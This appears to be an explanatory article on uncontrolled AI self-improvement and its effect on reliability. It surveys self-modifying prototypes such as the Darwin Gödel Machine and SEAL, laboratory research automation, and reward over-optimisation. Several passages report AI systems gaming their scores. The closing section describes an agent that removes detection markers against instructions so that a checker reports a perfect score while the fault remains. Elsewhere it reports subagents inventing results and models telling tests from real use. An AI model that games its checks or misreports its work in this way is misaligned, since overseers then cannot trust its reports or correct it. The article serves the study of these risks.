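# Uncontrolled self-improvement in AI systems as a source of unreliability

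## What the concern says

Self-improvement is a change to an AI system that the system, or an earlier version of it, proposes or makes to raise its capability. The change may alter the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its outputs, or only the scaffold, which is the software around the model (its prompts, tools, memory and control code). When each version is also better than the last at making the next one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, explains it as a family tree in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), where people ask a current AI to create a better one, its child, and then ask the child for a child of its own. The AI company Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

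The concern is that AI systems which raise their own capability, without human control of each change, become harder to predict, check and rely on. It covers both the partial forms of self-improvement that exist and the full form, which nobody has disclosed. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, reports that AI writes most of the new code at several leading developers, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

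### The loop and who holds each step

Self-improvement of any kind has four steps. Someone or something proposes a change, makes it, scores the changed version, and keeps or rejects it. The cycle then repeats from whichever version was kept.

Suppose a coding assistant works from a file of standing instructions, and its logs show that it often reports a repair as finished without having run the program. The assistant adds an instruction to run the program before reporting, then works through 200 practice repairs. It gets 131 right, compared with 122 for the old version, so the new file replaces the old one. The assistant can make this change without much understanding of how it works, as long as it has permission to edit the file and a score for comparing the versions.

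A person can hold any of the four steps, and so can the system. Some possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who makes the change | What scores it | Who keeps or rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted programming | A person | The system | A person, with a test suite | A person |
| Automated search against a fixed test | The system | The system | A test that people wrote and the system cannot edit | A rule that people set |
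| Self-graded loop | The system | The system | The same model or a copy of it | The system |
| Open-ended loop | The system | The system | The system, by a standard it also revises | The system |

Self-improvement is uncontrolled when neither a person nor a check independent of the system decides which changes are kept. By this definition, automated search against a fixed test is controlled even though no person looks at the individual changes, while the self-graded loop is uncontrolled even if a person devised the whole scheme. Letting a system score its own changes gives up more control than letting it propose and make them. Zittrain's remarks lead to the bottom row of the table. Asked for a definition, he wondered how anyone would know what counts as "better" and suggested that people might ask each new AI to refine the answer. He thought that after a few generations the descendants could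 be quite different from their ancestors.

Control also varies by degree within each row. A person may review every change, one in fifty, or only the version that comes out at the end of the week. A test that people regard as fixed may sit in a folder the system can write to. The size of what a system changes is a poor guide to who controls it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys systems ranging from those that revise their own outputs, through those that train on data they generated, to those that conduct AI research. A company could have people judge every result of a large research project run by AI, while a small loop that rewrites prompts runs overnight with nobody watching.

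*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar distinction between weak and strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input to making better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. It is strong when the technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion at the leading AI companies and almost none of strong recursion, partly because its author suspects that people still specify most of the tasks, and so set the standard for the score. The companies publish little that would confirm or refute this. The author also wants people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", which would require reviewers to do more than approve work without checking it.

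### The argument in premises

Put as an argument, the concern has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The system changes itself.
2. People gathered their evidence about its behaviour on an earlier version.
3. The system itself makes the checks on the change, or the checks lag behind it.
4. So confidence in the system's behaviour should fall.

On this argument, the new version may well be better than the old one, but the people who depend on it are less justified in saying so.

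The argument depends mainly on how reliable the checks are, because change alone gives it little support. Every software update makes the old test results slightly out of date, and engineers respond by rerunning the tests. If an independent evaluator tested each new version before anyone used it, the evidence would be current and confidence could stay the same.

An independent check on each change can limit how unreliable a self-improving AI system becomes. Suppose testers measured a failure rate of 1 per cent on the original version, and the check guarantees that no accepted change adds more than a tenth of a percentage point. After 50 accepted changes, the failure rate is at most 6 per cent. That is a poor guarantee, but people can plan around it. Without the check, the original measurement puts no limit on the failure rate of the fiftieth version, which might be 0.5 per cent or 50 per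 cent.

The premise about checks combines two different problems. The first is that a model grading its own successor may share the blind spots that produced the error. The second is that improvement may begin to outpace people's ability to evaluate and supervise it, which is how Shivam states the worry in *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems*. An outside laboratory could evaluate version 12 flawlessly and still be of little help to people already using version 15. Slowing self-improvement would fix this delay but not the shared blind spots.

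There are reasonable replies to these concerns. The argument implies that changing a system weakens earlier evidence about it, but not by how much. A new line in a prompt leaves most of that evidence valid, whereas a newly trained successor may leave very little. Changes made by people can also be hard to predict. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large models as grown rather than designed; researchers can study individual mechanisms without a complete explanation of the whole. If people cannot foresee the effects of their own changes, letting an AI make the changes may reduce predictability less than expected. Checks that use AI are not necessarily unreliable, either. *Iron Makes Iron* points out that every frontier company's safety strategy already relies on AI systems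 to monitor other AI systems. Whether such a monitor counts as independent depends on how much it has in common with the system it watches.

These replies dispute the size of the drop in confidence, but not that there is one, at least where the checks really are dependent or late.

### Failing, forecasting and verifying

People who call a self-improving system "unreliable" may mean that it fails more often, that its behaviour and failures are harder to predict, or that its properties are harder to verify by proof or testing. Writers on the subject often treat these as the same claim, but a system can easily have one of these problems without the others.

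A hypothetical firm has an AI system that enters 100 invoices a day. Version A gets five wrong, always the ones in foreign currency. The firm knows this, so a clerk enters the foreign invoices by hand and no errors reach the books. The system then improves itself. Version B gets only one invoice a day wrong, but the errors follow no pattern that anyone has found, so the clerk cannot catch them. The system now makes a fifth as many errors as before, but one a day reaches the books, where none did before.

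Version B is hard to forecast, but its error rate is easy to verify. The firm runs it on a set of old invoices with known answers and counts the errors. Suppose version C behaves exactly like version B on new invoices, but was trained on the answers to the old ones at some point in the improvement loop. It will get every old invoice right, however it does on new ones. Version C fails on new invoices no more often than version B, and its failures are no harder to forecast, but the firm can no longer use the old invoices to measure its error rate.

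Something similar has happened outside the example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, and that they fabricated facts less often. Over the same period, reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. People were still directing the development of these systems, so the finding does not show that self-improvement causes this pattern, only that AI systems can become more reliable while their reliability becomes harder to check.

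The same review defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, which is closest to the claim about failing. But it also states that developers often cannot "anticipate specific failure modes" or show that such failures will not occur. These are the problems of forecasting and verification, which existed before any system began to improve itself on a large scale.

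### Why speed is a different claim

Much of the public argument about recursive self-improvement is about how fast it will go. Researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, say they study the subject to forecast capabilities and learn whether to expect an acceleration. Google DeepMind's safety policy, quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), describes the risk as the misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, which could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Neither statement covers whether a system that has changed itself will behave as people expect.

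A person can worry that self-improvement will be unreliable without expecting it to be fast. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent, and generalist forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. Someone who thinks even 8 per cent is too high can still worry about a system that improves a little each month and evaluates its own results. Conversely, a game-playing system can improve very quickly and leave no doubt about whether it wins. Shivam reports a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that self-improving systems have made rapid gains in games, where outcomes are easy to measure, but that the real world is "way messier".

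Speed does affect reliability in one way, because checks take time. The faster new versions replace old ones, the more outdated people's evidence about the version in use becomes. Measurements of the pace of AI-driven progress are therefore relevant, but only as an input to the argument.

### From Good to the present

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The paper is not mainly a warning, since it opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. But Good adds the condition, quoted in Scribner's *What "RSI"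 means* (2026), that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Given the concern about self-improvement, this is an odd safeguard, because it relies on the machine whose reliability is in doubt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later named the starting point of this process "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It may begin with very little intelligence and reach human level or beyond after many rounds, and success depends on "adequate starting conditions". People have no part in the later versions, so nearly all the checking has to be done on the first. Yudkowsky discussed the idea in a long 2002 paper on general intelligence, though he later told a mailing list that many of his opinions had changed (Yudkowsky, 2006). *From Seed AI to Technological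 Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the literature, analysed the computational limits on such software, and put forward a theory meant to predict how it would behave in general.

The picture of a program editing its own source code fits present systems badly. Deep learning models acquire their abilities from data, and nobody writes those abilities down as instructions that a later version could read and correct. This is one reason why Bengio and colleagues, writing sixty years after Good, discuss self-improvement in terms of automating AI research, which might speed up progress and bring loss-of-control scenarios closer. They count Good, with Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, among the founders of computing who raised concerns about losing control of machines. Their section on reliability does not discuss self-improvement. Drawing on work published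 before December 2025, they find "minimal empirical understanding" of what happens when AI automates its own research and development, and major uncertainty about how much human oversight the process will need.

Developers and researchers have since raised the concern more urgently. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, and that it is becoming harder to determine exactly how capable a model is. Anthropic has warned that misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people intend, may compound as models build their successors. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He expects automated research to bring much faster gains within a year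 or two, and he argues that present training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, argues that self-improvement could make today's safety tests obsolete.

Scribner reports that some critics regard the recent milestones as merely automated coding. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that researchers' growing use of AI looks like the early stages of Good's loop to some observers and like ordinary tool use to others. The Institute for Security and Technology, which started a programme on the subject with a grant of $875,000, says that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring.

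## How AI systems improve themselves today

Most systems that improve themselves today are research prototypes, and each changes only part of itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as a procedure that a system writes to modify itself. In principle this could be any code, but designers allow much less because such a wide range of changes would be hard to build and score. This choice of limits matters for reliability because it affects how much of a change people can read afterwards and how easily they can undo it.

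### Reading and undoing a change

| What changes | What a person can read | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory and prompts | The whole change, in ordinary language | Delete or restore the text |
| Scaffold | The whole change, as program code | Return to a saved copy of the code |
| Weights | The training data and settings, but not what the new numbers do | Reload a saved copy of the weights |
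| The training of a successor | The training code, the data and the test results | Go back to the old model |

Stored notes are the easiest changes to inspect, but reading one does not show what effect it will have. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces notes that a system stored for its later versions while it learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept. In one note, the system wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the two needed to be combined. The advice seems sensible, but twenty minutes later the system recorded that generation 66 was accepting 94 per cent of papers and that accuracy had dropped to 52 per cent. Although a note is easy to delete, deleting it does not reverse the changes that later versions made because of it.

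A scaffold is program code, so a programmer can compare a new version line by line with the previous one. The effect of a change is harder to predict, because the same tool may help one model and make another perform worse.

Changes to a model's weights are much harder to interpret. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, shifts a very large number of values slightly, and people usually cannot match a single value to a fact or a habit. Reading the examples does not show what the model learned from them. Undoing an update is also imprecise. If a system has updated its weights ten times and the third update turns out to be harmful, reloading the weights from before that update also discards the seven that followed it.

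A newly trained successor can differ from the old model in every respect. The developer can return to the old model if it has kept a copy, but understanding what changed requires records of the training, which can lack detail. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this contribution.

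### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. It adapts a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical coding agent, so it tests its rewrites instead.

They began with one simple agent. It consisted of a model whose weights stayed frozen, a command line, and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The system then generated 80 new agents, each in the same way:

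1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the official tests for that task. It then writes up one general improvement, in the form of a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get a further 140.
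5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent but has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

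A child agent enters the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Its score affects how often it has children of its own. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3 per cent of the generated agents could still edit code, so almost half of the self-modifications broke the ability needed to make the next one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. Zhang and colleagues regard this tolerance as a strength, because a worse version may lead to a better one later. When they removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, progress almost stopped, with a score of 23 per cent on SWE-bench.

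With the archive, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. These tasks involve fixing real bugs in open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These gains came from ordinary engineering changes. The agents gave themselves an editor that could show and replace individual lines, made several attempts at each task, and had another model choose the best attempt.

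Much of the gain did not depend on improving the agent that made the changes. In a comparison run, the original agent made every change, no matter how good its descendants had become, and the run reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench. By that measure, 19 of the 30 percentage points gained came from search with the original agent making the changes, and the other 11 came from letting better agents make them.

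The gains also carried over unevenly to other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent in the original scaffold. The Polyglot scaffold, which had evolved with a different model doing the exercises, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues read both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second hardly supports this. A scaffold that has passed its tests with one model needs testing again when the model changes.

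One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Much of that went to testing, since testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive recorded every change, so a person could trace a fault and restore an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behaviour and no answers copied from the official tests, although one agent gamed its score in a side experiment on hallucination.

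### Successors that change more of the loop

People wrote the diagnostic step in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the system could not alter it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite its whole procedure for proposing and making changes. This gave it no advantage over the older system on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, where its score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. The change made more difference outside programming. In predicting which papers a conference would accept, the new system rose from 0 to 71 per cent, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. A version of the older system that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent, and the difference between 59 and 71 was not statistically significant.

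A transfer test gives more direct evidence that the part of the program that makes modifications had itself improved. After this part had developed on paper review and robot training, the researchers had it build graders for Olympiad mathematics. Its best grader after 50 rounds scored 0.62, while the unimproved version made no progress. But the advantage did not last when whole systems continued improving for 200 rounds. Those that began with the experienced program reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, again not a significant difference. The experiments show a system getting better at improving itself, but not that the process accelerates.

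*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, rather than by the agent's own score alone. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, so the version that finishes may not be the version that started. That leaves no obvious moment to test the new version before it does real work.

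### SEAL

SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, changes a model's weights. They compare it to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam, because a model learns little from training on the original text alone. They tested a small model on questions about passages it could no longer see. It answered 32.7 per cent correctly before any training and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage itself.

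SEAL trains a model to write better training material for itself, using two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, which is a list of statements that follow from the passage. A program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the self-edit, storing the result in a small set of additional weights, and then tests the updated model with questions about the passage. In the outer loop, the program tries five self-edits for each passage and picks the one whose updated model scores best. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones it picked. Two rounds, with 50 passages each, raised accuracy to 47.0 per cent.

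The inner loop computes θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where θ is the current weights, SE is the self-edit and SFT is supervised fine-tuning. The outer loop rewards the self-edit based on how well the updated model, θ′, answers. The reward therefore depends on θ as well as the self-edit, so a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one. Zweiger and colleagues note that this makes old scores stale, so they score every self-edit on the current model. Scoring each one takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning and testing a model.

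Training the model to write self-edits clearly helped, since its self-edits before training gave only 39.7 per cent. Study material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent, slightly less than SEAL on single passages. SEAL's lead was wider when the model learned 200 passages together, at 43.8 per cent against 39.4.

In a second experiment the model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent, or from 8 to 29 successes in 40 attempts. The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the evaluation used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each. The puzzles were also chosen because a model of this size could solve them with the right training.

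Forgetting is the result most relevant to reliability. Zweiger and colleagues updated the model's weights after each passage in a series and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually as updates accumulated, though it did not collapse. They had not trained the model to retain earlier knowledge, and the reward covered only the new passage, so a self-edit could receive the full reward while damaging older knowledge. A person reading the self-edit would see a list of true statements about the new passage and could not tell from it which older facts the update would weaken.

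Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, tried to fix this by putting the forgetting into the score. Their model reads a passage and names up to ten of its own layers, the successive stages through which it processes text, and the program updates only those. During training, the program tries ten such selections for each passage and keeps the one with the highest reward,

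r = u − λf,

where *u* is how well the model has learned the new passage, *f* is how much it has lost on earlier ones, and λ sets how heavily the loss counts. Wang and colleagues report that this improved both learning and retention compared with ordinary fine-tuning on one passage after another. The penalty can only protect material that the program retests, however, so a loss elsewhere in the model would not lower the reward.

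After training, the model specifies its layers once and the program commits the update without comparing alternatives, so the individual updates are uncontrolled.

### People and models in a laboratory

Large AI developers run the loop on a much bigger scale and divide the steps between people and models. Models do particularly well when someone else has set the goal and a program can check the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this kind, which the company repeats for each new model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

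Anthropic warns in a footnote that these multiples depend heavily on how wasteful the starting code is and are not speedups of real training. It considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with a skilled person, who would need four to eight hours to make the same code 4 times faster. The test measures how well Claude can change a given piece of code and time the result. It does not cover the choice of what to work on, or whether a change that passes the checks has side effects they miss.

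Anthropic also had agents research how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

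Research is harder for agents when nobody can specify in advance how to score the results. Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits for each question. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agents' work as a conference reviewer would.

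The agents searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. A person had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the scaffold. When the research team asked eleven collaborators for predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Both papers were still clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started from ideas that the authors found reasonable, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave them up too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers identified many of the weaknesses that the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a new approach. Both agents' final reports cited the verdict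 of the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The agents also exceeded the page limit and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Most of the failures were errors of judgement, and the agents were fairly honest about their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Five times, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. This is a small piece of evidence that an AI system can effectively check the work of a closely related one, at least when it is instructed to verify what it receives.

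Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance either. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold produced similar failures, except that this agent used up its budget in just over two days.

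The team also tried a small self-improvement loop, in which it gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of the pilot runs and asked it to repair the scaffold. The model drew broad conclusions from a single example and changed rules throughout the scaffold without addressing the main problems. Anthropic limits this model's abilities in frontier AI research, so a less restricted model might have done better.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's because they concern different kinds of work. The two groups disagree about which kind matters more for progress in AI. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, much of the work can be automated even if models never acquire good research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.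 If Anthropic is right, a developer could automate most of the loop while its models still misjudge which results to believe, and the people who make those judgements would have many more results to assess.

### Which steps people still hold

| Case | Who proposes changes | Who makes them | What scores them | What decides whether to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A separate model, following instructions people wrote | The agent | Public benchmarks | A rule people wrote |
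| *Hyperagents* | The agent | The agent | Tasks and measures people chose | A rule people wrote |
| SEAL, in training | The model | A program people wrote | Questions with reference answers | A rule people wrote |
| Self-consolidating models, after training | The model | A program people wrote | No test before the update | The program keeps every update |
| Anthropic's training-code test | Claude | Claude | A timer and fixed correctness checks | Claude, within those checks |
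| Kirgis and colleagues' experiment | People set the question, agents the experiments | Agents | AI reviewers, then the original authors | Agents during the work, the authors at the end |

People no longer propose most of the changes, and they make almost none themselves. They still choose the problem in every case, and usually the standard for scoring results. In the prototypes, they make these choices once, before the loop starts, and leave the individual changes to a program. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues was the only case in which experts judged the substance of the output, and they took days to review two papers.

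Researchers are already considering how to let AI systems do the scoring too. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions, because most texts do not come with any. Wang and colleagues have a variant that needs no questions and rewards an update for increasing the probability the model assigns to the new text. The *Hyperagents* team kept the evaluation fixed for stability and safety, but the paper lists letting the system modify its own evaluation as a promising next step.

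## When the score that guides improvement is wrong

A self-improvement loop keeps the changes that raise a score, so it can improve only what its evaluator measures. SEAL's reward covered new passages, for example, and the model gradually forgot older ones. Even for the qualities an evaluator does measure, every score contains some error, so a loop that keeps the highest score tends to keep variants whose scores are too high.

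### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose each variant's score *s* is its true quality *q* plus an error *e*. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loop makes 100 variants and keeps the one with the highest score.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The winner's expected score is therefore 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is quality:

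expected q = s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

Both variances are 1 here, so half of the winner's score is quality, about 1.8, and the rest is luck. A perfect evaluator would have found a variant with a quality of 2.5.

A noisier evaluator picks a winner with a higher score but lower quality. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the winner scores 5.6 on average, but its quality averages only 1.1, a fifth of the score. Searching more variants does improve quality in this model. Under the original evaluator, the highest-scoring of 10,000 variants has an expected quality of 2.7 and an expected score of 5.4, so the overstatement also grows.

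The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, improved less than the score guiding its search indicated. Its best agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 Polyglot exercises used in the search, up from 14 per cent for the first agent. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on the full benchmark, it solved 30.7 per cent, up from 14.2, so the gain was just over two-thirds as large. The first agent scored almost the same on both sets, which suggests that the 50 exercises were not much easier than the rest. The gap more likely arose because the search selected agents by their scores on a small test.

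Retesting the top-scoring version on new tasks exposes a score inflated by luck, because the same luck is unlikely to recur. Errors built into the evaluator will go undetected, though, because they affect the retest too. For example, a grader that overrates long answers will overrate them again.

### Rare but large errors

Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless, because very large ones almost never occur. But suppose one variant in 1,000 also triggers a bug in the evaluator that adds 20 points to its score. Among 100 variants, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one triggers the bug, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.6. Among 10,000 variants, about ten will trigger it, and one of those will win. The winner's expected score is then about 22, but its expected quality falls from 1.6 to about 1.1, because it is effectively chosen from only about ten variants.

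Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out the general case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If errors have a heavy tail and true quality has a sufficiently lighter one, a very high score nearly always results from one enormous error. As the score required for acceptance rises, the expected quality of accepted variants falls back to the average for all variants. With independent errors whose tails are light enough, expected quality keeps rising with the required score, provided that quality has no upper limit.

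Which case applies depends on the evaluator. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extremely high scores and found none high enough to matter. This is reassuring about those two models, but they point out that the errors are probably not independent of quality, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

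They also note that a limit on the score prevents the extreme result. However, a cheating variant can still rank first. If a test is marked out of 100, a variant that exploits a bug to score 100 beats one that scores 85 without cheating.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured how quality changes as a system optimises harder against a faulty score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

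They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score *R* followed one of two curves. For best-of-n, which generates *n* answers and picks the one that the proxy scores highest, the curve was

R = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, it was

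R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watches only that score cannot tell when quality has peaked. The formula came from runs with up to 1,000 answers and later predicted the results with up to 60,000.

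Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the fall in quality, because quality would then make up a constant share of the score and always rise with it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to optimisation that leads the model towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps.

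Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a small one, which counts against the idea that capability alone makes the problem worse. But the team considered its models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The experiment also did not capture any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

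Later work supports the basic pattern and revises the details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the evaluator. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

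√min(log M, K).

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no gain, and only new data can raise the ceiling. The ceiling rises very slowly, with the square root of log *M*, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million lifts it by about 41 per cent. A self-improvement loop whose evaluator learns nothing new would therefore eventually stop making real gains. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log *M* fitted the gains well. With the smallest proxy, log *M* itself fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also used a large model in place of people.

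According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

When the score is wrong, quality does not always rise before it stalls or falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an evaluator that adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking correct, so selection still works perfectly. At the other extreme, *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training rewarded surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

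The same thing can happen when a system changes only its prompt. Wahi reports that one revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

### A perfect score without a repair

In one case, a self-modifying system called the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the evidence that its score relied on. The underlying model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text, without using the tool. *Sakana AI's The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an article by one of the organisations behind the system, describes an invented log showing that all the tests had passed. The log entered the agent's context, and the agent proceeded as if its code had passed.

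Zhang's team asked the system to fix this fault in itself. The program added markers to the record of every real tool call, and a checker searched the model's own text for those markers, which would indicate an imitation. Each agent worked on three programming tasks and received a score from 0 to 2. One variant scored 1.67 by reducing the fault, partly by removing invented tool results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. The checker then found nothing to report, but the fault remained.

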